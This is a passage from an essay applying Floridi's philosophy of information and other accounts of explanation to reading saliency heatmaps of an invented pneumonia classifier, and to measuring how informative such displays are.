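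Each link in the network has a capacity, the largest number of answers it could carry, and a flow, the number it actually carries. Whatever reaches an intermediate point has to leave it. A cut is any set of links whose removal would separate the source from its destination, and a theorem states that the largest possible flow equals the capacity of the cut with the smallest total capacity. If the source could provide thirty answers about the kettle but they all had to pass through a witness who could relay only six, four of the ten questions would remain open. A historian studying the assassination of Julius Caesar has the same difficulty, because the events in Rome could answer all her questions but she can learn only as much as the surviving testimony passes on.

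Floridi thinks people could plausibly quantify real accounts, since a few yes/no questions are often enough to explain something. Even if nobody could do so in practice, he adds, the simplified model would still clarify what an account is. The model doesn't specify which questions to ask or how to answer them correctly. He compares himself to an engineer who designs a communication system without caring what messages it will carry.

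With accounts in place, he can define knowledge. A person knows that p if and only if

1. p is semantic information, and therefore true;
2. some further information q correctly accounts for p;
3. she holds the information that p;
4. she holds the information that q accounts for p.

The owner of the stopped watch satisfies the first and third conditions, but the position of the watch's hands has no connection with the present time. Floridi lists this among the cases in which nobody can properly ask the further questions, so the information cannot become knowledge. Other information must remain mere information because its source is out of reach, as with some archaeological finds from prehistoric civilisations.

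On this account, knowledge comes in degrees. Mary may know that her television is broken because she can answer a few basic questions about it, while a repairer can answer many more. That seems right, but older definitions, on which a person either knows something or doesn't, have difficulty allowing for it.

The second condition requires the account to be correct, and Mary may have no way to tell whether hers is. Floridi admits that his theory doesn't help her with this, but replies that every theory of knowledge faces the same sceptical doubt and that he never set out to remove it. This is a fair defence of the definition, but under that definition a person can have an answer for every question and still lack knowledge if the answers are wrong.

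### The painting that stays silent

In *Perception and Testimony as Data Providers*, Floridi (2014) turns the idea into a test that one person could apply to another. He names the test after Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates compares writing to painting. The figures in a painting look alive, but "if one asks them a question, they preserve a solemn silence". Socrates says written words have the same fault, because a reader who questions them only gets the same words again.

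Floridi's example is a dishwasher with a flashing yellow light. Alice sees the light and tells Bob. If Bob asks how she knows and she can only repeat that the light is flashing, she has at most a piece of information. She might have guessed it or dreamt it, or she might know no other sentence of English. She might also be right by accident, like the owner of the stopped watch, if the light she saw had stopped flashing and a different yellow light had started just before Bob walked into the kitchen.

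Alice passes the Phaedrus test only if she can, at least potentially, answer further questions such as "How come the light is flashing?" and "How come it is this light and not another one?" If she understands that the dishwasher is running out of salt and that the manufacturer installed the light to signal this, she can explain what she saw. Floridi thinks that anyone who credits Alice with knowledge merely for seeing the light would also have to credit a simple electronic sensor that can register it.

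Being told about the light is no better than seeing it. Floridi imagines that Alice was out of the kitchen and heard about it from a well-trained parrot. The parrot's report is true, so Alice now holds the information. But she can't question the parrot further, and if she has nothing else to go on, she can't explain the light herself.

A true sentence can therefore fail the test, as a painting does. The dishwasher's manual contains the sentence "a flashing yellow light means the salt is running out", but Floridi does not count the manual as knowing anything. Someone who translates a picture into a statement has something that can be true, but she still needs the further answers to know it.

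## A heatmap read as an answer, and objections to the account

Floridi developed his account using the examples of beer in a fridge and a map of the London Underground. His article does not discuss heatmaps, so applying it to the overseer's chest X-ray is a reconstruction. Suppose that, in this fictitious case, the classifier gives the X-ray a pneumonia score of 3.1, and the product flags every patient whose score is above 2.5. As before, the heatmap shows a red marker and dark lungs.

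### From a red patch to a yes

The overseer first has to describe the heatmap in words. If she reads a colleague the score of every pixel over the phone, he can redraw the heatmap without learning anything about the classifier. It is more useful to describe regions she can recognise, such as the marker, the heart and the two lungs. She could then tell him "the marker has the highest score on the map" or "the pneumonia score depends on the marker".

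The first sentence follows from the colours if she knows their code. Some programs rescale each heatmap so that its highest value gets the strongest red. The marker would then look the same whether it scored 0.8 or 0.0008. In *Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited*, De Medeiros (2026) argues that the need for a code is a general problem for Floridi, who defines information as data that are, among other things, well formed. He objects that data can be well formed only relative to a code, and that a code already involves meaning, so the definition presupposes what it should explain. His example is the Voynich Manuscript, whose symbols follow patterns like those of a language although nobody has deciphered them. Even if Floridi could answer this objection, the overseer would still have to get the colour key and the scaling from the company.

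The overseer cares about the second sentence, but it follows from the first only if the program's scores measure how much the classifier's output depends on the marker. She can check this by having someone change the marker and run the classifier again, just as the Underground traveller could check her directions by making the trip.

Floridi would next split the second sentence into a query, "What does the pneumonia score depend on in this image?", and a result, "The marker". "The lungs" could also be a correct result, just as "in the fridge" and "in the kitchen" can both correctly answer where the beer is. A colleague who hears only "the marker" may think the score depends on nothing else.

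Asking yes-or-no questions avoids this. The answer to "Does the score depend on the marker?" is "Yes", and whether the score depends on the lungs is a separate question. If the overseer divides the image into six regions, she has six such questions and 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of answers. Learning that the score depends on the marker rules out 32 of them and leaves the questions about the other five regions open.

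### Fixing what the question means

"Depends on" is still vague. Watson, Gultchin, Floridi and colleagues (2024) hold that necessity and sufficiency are the building blocks of all successful explanations. The marker is necessary for this flag if removing the marker makes the flag disappear. It is sufficient if the classifier flags any X-ray that has the marker, whatever the lungs look like. An engineer would test necessity by covering the marker in this X-ray, and sufficiency by pasting it onto X-rays of healthy patients.

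Floridi's three settings make the question more definite still. The overseer might choose these:

- context: this version of the classifier, this X-ray, and a copy in which an engineer has covered the marker with the grey of the background around it;
- level of abstraction: whole regions, and scores rounded to one decimal place;
- purpose: finding out whether the marker contributed to the score at all.

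The engineer runs the copy, and the score falls from 3.1 to 2.8. With these settings, "yes" is correct.

A clinician, by contrast, wants to know whether to discount the flag, so she is asking whether the product would have flagged this patient without the marker. It would have, since the score without the marker is 2.8, still above the threshold of 2.5. Answering only "yes, it depends on the marker" would therefore mislead her.

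The level at which the question is asked matters just as much. Suppose the marker occupies 400 pixels that contribute equally. Covering one of them lowers the score by 0.3/400 = 0.00075, which disappears in the rounding. If the overseer tests each pixel this way, the score will appear not to depend on any of them, although it depends on the marker as a whole. At a coarser level, the overseer could ask whether the score depends on which hospital took the image. Covering the marker doesn't settle that, because the classifier might also recognise the hospital by the brightness of its images.

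For another patient, the same marker might raise the score from 2.3 to 2.6 and make the difference between a flag and no flag. At the overseer's own hospital, which prints no marker, the question has no proper answer. Answering yes or no would assume that there is a marker, so the question fails the check that Floridi calls verification.

### Two routes to the same answer

Commutation now has a concrete meaning. The overseer can take her answer from the heatmap, or she can have the engineer cover the marker and watch the score. "Yes" is correct only if the first route leads her to what the second would show. If s(x) is the score of the X-ray and s(x′) the score of the covered copy, the second route gives

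s(x) − s(x′) = 3.1 − 2.8 = 0.3.

A heatmap method would be a good proxy for this kind of question if it highlighted a region exactly when covering that region changed the score by an agreed amount.

Floridi counts "sugar is soluble in water" as information, and "the score depends on the marker" is the same kind of statement. The score can depend on the marker even if nobody ever covers it, just as sugar is soluble while it sits in the bowl. But to find out whether the score does depend on the marker, someone has to cover the marker and see if the score changes.

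This is easier with a classifier than with most things people try to explain. A trained classifier normally gives the same image the same score each time, nothing outside the image affects the score, and an engineer can easily run thousands of altered copies. But the overseer may be unable to run such tests if the company sends her only a finished heatmap. She is then a passive viewer, like someone watching television. Floridi writes that theories of truth often seem made for such viewers, while his own is for people who build things and interact with them.

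Researchers in explainable AI have a similar idea. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) quotes a definition of an explanation as an interface that is both "an accurate proxy of the decision-maker and comprehensible to humans". Commutation covers only accuracy. Another definition quoted in the paper covers comprehensibility, because it says that whether something is an explanation depends on how it interacts with the learner's knowledge, situation and goals.

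A heatmap can also be right by luck. A faulty program might paint the upper corner red on every X-ray, whatever classifier it is run on. Its heatmap is correct in this case, so by Floridi's definition the overseer has a piece of information. But like the owner of the stopped watch, she has no reason to trust the program's next heatmap.

### What a reader can and cannot get from the map

If the overseer doubts the heatmap and asks the company to run the program again, she will normally get the same picture, which no more confirms the first than a second copy of a newspaper confirms what is printed in it. A different method is only slightly better as a check if it also starts from the gradient, because the two results are not independent.

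Less closely related methods may disagree, and Watson and colleagues describe explanation tools as mutually inconsistent and often unreliable. Floridi (2010), in *The Philosophy of Information as a Conceptual Framework*, gives the example of a chef who hears that a guest both is and is not a vegetarian, which doesn't help him choose a meal. An overseer has the same problem when one heatmap supports yes and another supports no. She may be able to resolve it by writing down what each method measures. One map may show the effect of very slight changes and the other a comparison with a reference image, in which case both can be correct. If both methods measure the same thing, at least one map is wrong, and she needs the engineer's test to find out which.

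A subtler difficulty is that when a heatmap is read as a yes-or-no answer, all the content is in the question. Suppose the red patch covers the marker, the end of the collarbone and the edge of the image. Three readers, one asking whether the classifier uses the marker, another the bone and the third the edge, would all see red and conclude yes. A human colleague might ask what they meant, but a picture cannot. Floridi does not draw this conclusion, but it follows for anyone who starts from a picture and has to find the question, because she can put what she thinks she sees into the question and then take the colour as a yes. Experiments can show how often people do this. The overseer can guard against it by writing down her question, and the pattern that would count as a no, before she opens the heatmap.

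She will also have further questions. *Explaining Explanations* (2018), a survey of research on interpreting machine learning, suggests that a why-question has its answer when nobody can keep asking why. The heatmap leaves her far from that point:

- How come the classifier uses the marker? The training records might show that it went together with the disease.
- How come it uses this marker and not just any bright object in the corner? An engineer could paste in other shapes.
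- How well does it detect pneumonia when there is no marker? She would need X-rays from her own hospital with confirmed diagnoses.
- Should a classifier use the marker at all? The survey lists such "why-should" questions separately, and they require a judgement about medicine.

Her decision depends mostly on the third question, which concerns images that the heatmap does not cover.

### Whether words can carry the whole picture

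Everything so far relies on Floridi's first step, the translation into statements. Krebs (2011), in *Philosophy of Information and Pragmatistic Understanding of Information*, likes treating information as answers to questions but doubts that the answers have to be statements. Someone who wonders what a stranger looks like can find out from a photograph, and she then remembers an appearance. Maps, gestures and films can answer questions about where something is or how something is done. Krebs also mentions a world map that shows the true relative sizes of the continents. People learn far more from it than that their usual map misled them. He thinks nobody can put visual patterns fully into words.

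Floridi's article appeared before this criticism, but it begins to answer it. He promised a translation only at the level of detail people need. That is convincing for a question such as "Does the stranger have a beard?" but less convincing for "Which person in this crowd is he?" Someone who has memorised a long description may pick out the wrong man, while someone who has seen the photograph recognises the right one at once. Floridi judges a translation by whether the listener can make the trip, and here the listener can't. He could say that a longer description would work in principle, but someone searching a crowd has to choose immediately.

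If Krebs is right, people can learn from heatmaps without being able to say what they have learned. An engineer who has looked at thousands of them might recognise the heatmaps of a faulty classifier the way people recognise faces, and a caption would leave out whatever she responds to. Someone could test her skill by mixing heatmaps from faulty and sound classifiers and counting how many she sorts correctly, but they would need another way to know which classifiers are faulty. Krebs's objection would remove the need to put every heatmap into words, but not the need for that independent check. Recognition of this kind would be less useful to the overseer, who has to give the company a reason it can dispute.

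Krebs also objects to describing information as something that travels from a source to a receiver. He compares this to the advice to sweat out a fever, which treats a fever as a substance that could leave the body. What people learn depends on their interests and abilities as well as on what is in front of them. Floridi compares information with food, and whether something is food also depends on who eats it, so he and Krebs are closer on this point than Krebs's criticism suggests. Both give the overseer grounds to distrust a company that claims its heatmaps "contain" the explanation regardless of who reads them.

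### Whether information has to be true

The philosopher James Fetzer rejects Floridi's condition that information must be true. De Medeiros reports that Fetzer argues false theories can be scientifically productive. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist. Fetzer thinks that excluding such theories makes a concept of information poorer.

According to de Medeiros, Floridi replies that a false statement can contain true information, imply it or lead someone to it, and that this true information is what helps. The philosopher Sequoiah-Grayson defended him, arguing that Fetzer had misjudged how much the theory was meant to cover. Floridi defended the condition again when other critics attacked it. In *The Philosophy of Information*, Floridi (2010) points out that people who ask when the supermarket opens never add that they want a true answer. If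 they find it closed, they can complain that they got no information. He doesn't mind if others use the word more loosely, just as shops sell tomatoes with the vegetables although botanists class them as fruit.

He also describes how a driver learns that his car battery is flat. A red light flashes, his eyes and nerves process the signal, and he combines it with what he knows about cars. People may call every stage "information", but only the message at the end can be true or false. The same holds for a heatmap program, which passes numbers through many steps before anyone reads a claim from the result.

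De Medeiros doubts that Floridi can always separate out a true part. His example is the ideal gas model, which Fleisher's defence also relies on. He sees no true part of it that makes it useful. A physicist would call the model correct to within a certain margin, and de Medeiros thinks Floridi's theory cannot express this. But the question can include the margin. The answer to "Is the marker's effect 0.3?" may be no, while the answer to "Is it between 0.2 and 0.4?" is yes. This works only if someone knows how large the error is, and a company that supplies heatmaps may not know.

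If Fetzer is right, a wrong heatmap is still information about the classifier, but false information. The overseer's work would hardly change, because she would have to check the heatmap either way. But when the company says "Our heatmaps give you information about the classifier", it would be promising only that the heatmaps mean something, whereas under Floridi's definition it would be promising that they are correct.

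The overseer can still draw a false conclusion from an accurate map under either definition. De Medeiros reports Fallis's argument that true representations often produce false beliefs, and that Floridi's framework cannot accommodate this. The overseer would form such a belief if she saw dark lungs on a gradient heatmap and concluded that the classifier ignores lungs. Floridi's account of questions does explain her mistake, which was to take a correct answer about slight changes as the answer to a question about large ones.

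### Whether information theory would be enough

Adriaans attacks the project from the opposite side. According to de Medeiros, he holds that the mathematical theories of information are too successful for philosophers to set them aside in favour of a truth condition. One of these theories measures the information in some data by the length of the shortest program that could print them, called their Kolmogorov complexity. It leads to a method for choosing between hypotheses, which is to prefer the hypothesis M that makes

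length of M + length of the data, given M

as small as possible. The choice is provisional, and new data can overturn it.

Suppose the overseer wants to tell someone who has the same 100 X-rays which ones the classifier flags. Listing a yes or a no for each takes 100 bits. The rule "it flags images with the marker" might take 20 bits to state and have three exceptions. Identifying one image among 100 takes about 7 bits, so the total is about 20 + 3 × 7 = 41 bits. If the rule "it flags images with cloudy lungs" is equally long but has ten exceptions, its total is about 90 bits, so the overseer should prefer the marker rule for now, without having to claim that it is true.

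Floridi answers that information theory is necessary but not sufficient. He compares Adriaans to someone who hopes to understand football through Newtonian physics. Every game has to obey the laws of motion, but those laws are the same at Wimbledon and the World Cup. Understanding a match also requires knowing what the players are trying to do.

The X-rays illustrate what he means. The marker rule describes which images the classifier flags, but at the first hospital the marker and the disease tend to occur together. A short rule about the marker might therefore fit quite well even if the classifier uses only the lungs. To find out whether it uses the marker, the overseer needs images in which an engineer has added or removed the marker. She can analyse the results mathematically, but she has to know that she is asking about dependence before she can decide which images to test. Adriaans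 could accept this and still say that the remaining work is mathematical.

If he is right, the overseer can ask which rule best fits the tests so far, instead of whether "the score depends on the marker" is true. A heatmap would then be useful to the extent that it helped her find a shorter description of how the classifier behaves. She could test this by predicting the scores of altered X-rays with and without the heatmap.

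## Questions about where and how a model works

Suppose the overseer finds that the pneumonia score depends on the marker, and the company agrees to repair the classifier. Its engineers need to know which parts of the network respond to the marker and what the network does with their output. Zednik sorts such questions using a scheme that the vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982, and asks which techniques can answer each one.

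### What, why, how and where

Marr distinguished three levels of analysis for explaining any system that processes information, from human vision to a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, people ask what the system does and why. At the algorithmic level, they ask how it does this, and at the implementational level, where.

Answering a what-question about the bank's loan system means giving the rule that turns each applicant's data into a risk figure. Answering a why-question also means showing that the rule tracks a regularity in the world, for instance that people with low incomes repay less often. An examiner who suspects discrimination has to find out whether the system associates a foreign birthplace with high risk. Zednik remarks that people with such questions need to look at the environment in which the system learned or works, not inside the system.

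| Question | What would answer it | Who mostly asks it | Techniques that Zednik assigns to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | The rule from inputs to outputs | People who enter data and receive outputs | Input heatmaps |
| Why does it do that? | A regularity in the world that the rule tracks | People who act on the outputs, examiners, applicants, people whose data trained the system | Input heatmaps, if the bright parts look like something recognisable |
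| How does it do it? | The states between input and output, and the steps that connect them | Engineers | Feature-detector identification, diagnostic classification |
| Where does this happen? | The physical components that carry out the steps | Engineers, sometimes regulators and people whose data it processes | Feature-detector identification, in special cases |

The third column is only a rough guide, since Zednik's own conclusion also assigns how-questions to examiners.

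Zednik's example of a heatmap that answers a why-question comes from a network that reads handwritten digits. When the input is a 2, the heatmap's bright pixels also look like a 2, and he takes this to show that the network answers "2" and not "7" because the image depicts a 2. He contrasts this with a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones by the weather in the photographs, in which case a heatmap would probably have highlighted the clouds.

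The red marker is like the clouds. But by Zednik's standard, the overseer also needs to know about the link between markers and pneumonia in the training images, which the heatmap doesn't show. Zednik also concedes that heatmaps are of limited use when a network tracks something people cannot recognise or name.

### Where in the image and where in the network

Someone who asks where the classifier detects pneumonia may mean a place in the X-ray, such as the left lung, or a place in the network, such as a unit in the fourth layer. Zednik's where-questions are about physical hardware, and questions about the unit belong to his how-questions. The hardware can matter to investigators who need data from a self-driving car after a fatal accident, or to people who want to know in which country a company processes their data. It rarely matters to someone judging a classifier that runs on ordinary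 chips.

A saliency map only highlights locations in the input. The program may work back through every layer to compute the map, but the map doesn't show which units carried the marker's influence. Two networks with quite different internal workings could produce the same map.

An attention map highlights patches of the image and has a label such as "layer 7, head 3", but it doesn't establish which parts of the image or the model the classifier's answer depends on. The label only identifies the weights somebody chose to display, and the classifier might give the same answer without that head. By the seventh layer, the row of numbers for the corner patch already contains information from other patches, so a high weight on the corner need not mean that the information came from there.

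To make a feature visualisation, the researcher first chooses a unit in the network, and the program then produces a picture that gives evidence about what that unit responds to. Suppose the engineers pick unit 212 and get an image full of small bright letters. The unit may detect markers, but they don't know whether forty other units also respond to markers, or whether unit 212 affects the pneumonia score. The picture also doesn't show which part of a particular patient's X-ray the unit responds to.

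The engineers can connect the two kinds of place by making a saliency map for the activation of unit 212 instead of the class score. The map would show which pixels of this X-ray raise the unit's activation. Zednik counts such highlighting as a possible step towards answering a how-question, but the engineers would still have to find out how the rest of the network uses that activation.

### What an answer to "how" would need

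Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, describes mechanistic explanations as identifying the parts of a system and the causal relations among them. To explain a neural network this way, an engineer would have to name the units, heads or directions involved and say what operation they perform and what altering one of them would change.

Two invented classifiers show why a list of important regions is not enough. In both, some units measure how cloudy the lungs are, on a scale *l* from 0 to 1. Others set *m* to 1 if there is a marker and to 0 if there isn't. The classifiers combine these numbers differently:

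- classifier A: s = 2l + m
- classifier B: s = 1 + 2lm

The product flags a patient if the score s is above 1.5. For an X-ray with a marker and moderately cloudy lungs (l = 0.5), both classifiers give a score of 2. Both also have a gradient of 2 for cloudiness and 1 for the marker. Covering either the marker or the cloudy area lowers both scores to 1. A heatmap based on the gradient, or on covering one region at a time, would therefore be identical for A and B.

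Yet A adds the marker to the evidence from the lungs, while B ignores the lungs unless there is a marker. Without one, B's score stays at 1. At the overseer's hospital, A would give a patient with l = 0.9 a score of 1.8 and flag her. B would give her a score of 1 and miss her, along with every other patient there.

The engineers can tell the two apart by holding the marker units at zero and running X-rays with different degrees of cloudiness. The score rises with cloudiness in A but not in B. The overseer could learn the same thing without looking inside the network, by testing X-rays that have no marker. That would be enough for her to reject B, but the engineers need to know how B works to repair it.

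The marker units in this example are what Zednik calls feature detectors. He sets three conditions for them: they respond reliably when the feature is present, few other units respond to it in the same way, and they significantly influence the output. A feature visualisation is evidence mainly about the first condition, and it only suggests that the units meet it. The engineers still have to test this by showing the network real markers.

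Zednik's main example is a study by Bau and colleagues of networks that generate photorealistic scenes, such as churches with trees around them. The researchers looked for units whose activity correlated with the presence of trees. Switching these units off removed the trees from the scenes, and switching them on added trees, with no loss of overall image quality. The researchers also removed unwanted textures by switching off the units responsible. This is much better evidence about how a network works than a picture of what excites a unit, because the researchers changed the units and saw the effect.

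Often no small group of units performs the task alone. Zednik describes a method for such cases, diagnostic classification, which Hupkes and colleagues used on networks that work out sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). A network could finish each bracket before going on, or it could keep a running total and flip the signs as needed. Just after reading the 3, it would hold −1 with the bracket method and 5 − 2 + 3 = 6 with the running total. The researchers trained a second network to estimate the intermediate result from the first one's activations, and its estimates fitted the running total better. However, they had to think of both methods beforehand. Zednik adds that it is unclear how anyone could use the second network's estimates to change what the first one does.

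The search for parts and operations now has its own field, mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require explanations in this field to be causal and falsifiable, among other things. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that explainable AI has so far divided the problem into pieces and failed to show how trained systems work as a whole. They think safety requires understanding the whole. The example of classifiers A and B supports their criticism of the piecemeal approach, because testing each region separately hides how the regions interact.

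Mechanistic interpretability may not yet be able to answer questions about where and how a model works. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that people often call the field "pre-paradigmatic" and that critics question its methods and the significance of its results. *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?* (Stein, 2026) addresses the more basic question in its title.

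### The algorithm, the code and the single run

Creel uses "transparency" to mean what someone can know about a computing system, and distinguishes three forms. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of a particular run, including the hardware and the data. She draws on Marr but argues that each form can exist without the others.

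An engineer who has a neural network's weights and an input X-ray can, at least for smaller networks, follow thousands of activations from layer to layer and work out the classification. Creel points out that the engineer may still not know why the network classified the X-ray correctly or how much each unit contributed. The engineer does not know what algorithm the network learned, even though she knows the learning algorithm used to train it.

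Saliency maps and attention maps describe a single run of a model. Creel argues that being able to follow one path through a system doesn't make the whole system transparent, since the easiest path might be the one that leads straight to an error message. Similarly, an easily readable heatmap of one X-ray doesn't make the classifier transparent.

A heatmap also shows only a small part of what there is to know about the run. Creel's examples of other problems include cosmic rays that corrupt data from balloon-borne telescopes, and bias in the risk scores that judges use in sentencing. The scores will be biased if developers base them on arrest records and the police are more likely to arrest people of one race for the same crime. Nobody can discover this bias from the algorithm or the code alone. The case of the severely ill patients at the first hospital is similar, because someone has to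 know how the company collected its X-rays to find the problem.

### The husky and the flute

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a saliency map doesn't show how a network uses the information in the highlighted areas. In her example, two heatmaps of the same dog photograph show the evidence for a Siberian husky and the evidence for a transverse flute. The heatmaps look essentially the same, so the husky map doesn't explain why the network would classify the picture as a husky rather than a flute.

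One photograph can't show how often saliency maps for different categories look alike. Rudin expects this to happen often, because saliency maps tend to highlight edges, and an image's edges are the same whatever category someone asks about. She therefore criticises showing only the map for the correct category. Readers who see a highlighted dog labelled "husky" gain confidence in both the map and the network, although the maps could be identical for every category even if the network were always wrong.

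Her argument also weakens Zednik's reading of the handwritten 2. If the heatmap mainly traces edges, a heatmap of the evidence for a 7 in the same image will also look like a 2. A reader would need to see that second heatmap before concluding that the resemblance explains the model's answer.

Rudin accepts that saliency maps can help people see which parts of an image a classifier does not use. This overstates what gradient maps show, because they measure only the effects of tiny changes to the image. She recommends using models that people can understand without a separate explanation. A more modest step would be for the engineers to compare the maps for several categories.

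### Maps for "why this and not that?"

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to build comparisons like the one between the husky and the flute into the map, though it doesn't discuss that example. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues think people misread saliency maps because nobody has said which question a map is meant to answer. Someone may want to know why the network chose "husky", why it chose "husky" and not "Shih-tzu", or why it chose any kind of dog. Floridi would say that these questions differ in their context, level of abstraction or purpose.

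Many methods need only a small change to produce a map for each question. The program runs the same calculation on a different quantity. If f is the score for a category, the choices include:

- "Why a husky?": f(husky)
- "Why a husky and not a Shih-tzu?": f(husky) − f(Shih-tzu)
- "Why a dog?": the sum of f over all the dog breeds
- "Why a car and not a truck?": the sum of f over the cars minus the sum over the trucks

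A contrastive map based on the plain gradient could help with Rudin's example. Suppose a pixel on the dog's outline raises both the husky score and the flute score at a rate of 0.5. It is bright on both ordinary maps but gets 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on the contrastive one. A pixel near the eye that raises the husky score at a rate of 0.6 and the flute score at 0.1 gets 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

The subtraction can mislead when a program compares one category with the rest of its group. Elisha and colleagues subtract the sum of the other scores, not their average. Their group of cars has ten members, so a pixel that raises every car's score at a rate of 0.5 gets 0.5 − 9 × 0.5 = −4 on the map for "Why a sports car and not another car?" A reader could take the −4 as strong evidence against a sports car, although the pixel doesn't favour any car over the others.

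To test the maps, the researchers blacked out the brightest 10 per cent of the pixels, then 20 per cent, and so on up to 90 per cent, and recorded how the network's probabilities changed. They designed a separate measure for each of four kinds of question. For "Why a car?", for example, they averaged the fall in probability over all the cars. They used three collections of photographs and four networks, two of them transformers, and tested five methods on each kind of network.

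The iterated integrated attributions method did best on all four measures. On the standard ImageNet photographs, with the ResNet-50 network, it scored 25.07 on questions that compare two categories. Grad-CAM, a common method that scores whole regions, got 22.64, and integrated gradients got 13.48. On questions about a whole group, the scores were 46.17, 42.58 and 27.64, in the same order. Three of the paper's four authors had helped develop the winning method. It came only third on an older measure of contrast, which the authors took as a sign that the older measure was faulty. They may be right, but a group with no stake in the method should repeat the comparison.

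Elisha and colleagues also conclude from the higher group scores that broad groups are easier to explain than narrow categories. This doesn't follow, because the measures use different formulas. The measure for "Why a car?" averages over at least five categories whose probabilities add up to no more than 1, so the average fall can't exceed 20 per cent. The published scores run from about 26 to 47, so they must be on some other scale. Comparing methods on the same measure is safer than comparing scores from different measures.

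The results suggest that the choice of method matters when someone asks a contrastive question. The tests did not involve readers, so they can't show whether people understand a contrastive map better than an ordinary one. The researchers also compared each photograph's top category with its closest rival from the same group, and did not test pairs as different as a husky and a flute.

Even an accurate contrastive map would address only part of Rudin's objection. If the dog's face is bright on the map for "husky and not Shih-tzu", the network may be using the blue eyes, the pattern of the fur or the shape of the muzzle. An engineer could change only the eye colour and see whether "husky" still scores higher than "Shih-tzu". To find out how the network turns eye colour into an answer, she would have to alter its units as well.

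## How to measure whether a display is informative

An engineer who can cover the marker on many X-rays and run the classifier again can find out whether it relies on the marker. If the overseer has only a heatmap, she needs to know how much she can learn from it about that reliance.

### Informativeness for one reader and one question

A display is informative to the extent that it reduces a particular reader's uncertainty about a stated question, provided the answer she draws from it is correct. How informative it is therefore depends on the question, the reader and what she already knows.

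The overseer's question about the marker is more general than her evidence. *ExSum* (2022), a paper on how people generalise from explanations of single cases, discusses X-rays that carry a hospital's watermark. People who claim that a model relies on the watermark usually mean that it does so in any image that has one. The overseer is likewise asking about every case where the marker appears.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. Before she sees the heatmap, the overseer gives a probability of 0.3 that the classifier relies on the marker. If it does, the marker lights up on the heatmap with a probability of 0.9. If it doesn't, the marker still lights up with a probability of 0.4, perhaps because the method favours sharp edges. Among 100 such classifiers, one would expect these results:

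| | Marker lit | Marker dark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the marker | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Does not rely on it | 28 | 42 | 70 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The probability that the classifier relies on the marker is 27/55, or about 0.49, when the marker is lit and 3/45, or about 0.07, when it is dark.

To express the change in bits, let p be the probability that the answer is yes. The reader's uncertainty is the average number of bits that the answer would give her:

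H(p) = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p)).

The overseer starts with H(0.3) = 0.88 bits of uncertainty. This rises to 1.00 bits if the marker is lit and falls to 0.35 if it is dark. The average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.55 × 1.00 + 0.45 × 0.35 = 0.71 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.17 bits. Tests that settled the question would remove all 0.88 bits, about five times as much.

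A lit marker, the alarming result, leaves her less certain than before, because she goes from being fairly confident that the classifier is sound to thinking the chances are almost even. She gets close to certain only if the marker is dark.

Now suppose the marker lights up with a probability of 0.9 whether or not the classifier relies on it. It would light up for 27 of the 30 classifiers that rely on it and 63 of the 70 that don't. The probability that a classifier relies on the marker, given that it lights up, is then 27/90 = 0.3. This is the same as before she saw the map, so the gain is zero even if the map looks striking.

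With the original rates of 0.9 and 0.4, the same heatmap is less informative to an engineer who already thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the classifier relies on the marker. Her expected gain is about 0.09 bits, and a colleague who has already settled the question by testing gains nothing.

Requiring the answer to be correct excludes false confidence. Suppose an overseer wrongly believes that a marker the classifier doesn't rely on will light up only once in a hundred times. When she sees a lit marker, she will be 97 per cent sure that the classifier relies on it, but she will be right in only about half of such cases. Asking readers how sure they feel therefore doesn't measure informativeness.

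Linguists have a similar way of measuring whether a reply is relevant. In an example from Warstadt and Agha (2022), someone asks about rain and hears "It's cloudy". The reply makes rain more likely but is compatible with both answers, so it is irrelevant under a strict theory. Warstadt and Agha tested van Rooy's proposal to measure relevance by how much a reply reduces uncertainty. A lit marker likewise makes one answer more likely without ruling out the other. By itself, it would get a negative score on van Rooy's measure because it leaves the overseer less certain, although the average score over both possible results can never be negative.

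*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) also accounts for the user's background when measuring how much an explanation reveals about the model's prediction. But the overseer can already see that the product flagged the patient. She wants to know what the flag depends on, so she has to measure how much the display reveals about that instead.

### What the information is worth for a decision

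A display may provide more bits of information without changing what the overseer does. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) instead values a signal by how much it could improve a decision. The value is R − R₀, where R is the average result for a perfectly rational person who uses the signal and R₀ is the best average result without it.

Suppose that approving a sound classifier earns 10 points, approving one that relies on the marker loses 20, and rejecting a classifier scores 0. Without the heatmap, the overseer should approve, because approving earns 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point on average. With it, she should approve only if the marker is dark. Out of 100 classifiers, she would approve 42 sound ones and 3 bad ones, for an average of (42 × 10 − 3 × 20)/100 = 3.6 points. The heatmap therefore adds 2.6 points, while a test that always distinguished sound classifiers from bad ones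 would add 6.

If a wrong approval loses only 10 points, she should approve even when the heatmap highlights the marker, since 28 of those 55 classifiers are sound. The heatmap still gives her 0.17 bits, but it has no value for this decision. These values are upper limits because they assume the reader draws the right conclusion from every map.

### Where the probabilities could come from

To find the 0.9 and the 0.4, someone has to make heatmaps for classifiers whose dependence on the marker they already know, because the overseer can't get these probabilities from her own heatmap. A researcher could train 100 classifiers on X-rays in which the marker always accompanies the disease, and confirm by removing the marker that they rely on it. She could train another 100 on X-rays in which the marker appears at random, and confirm that they don't rely on it. If the heatmaps highlight the marker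 for 90 of the first group and 40 of the second, she can estimate the two probabilities as 0.9 and 0.4.

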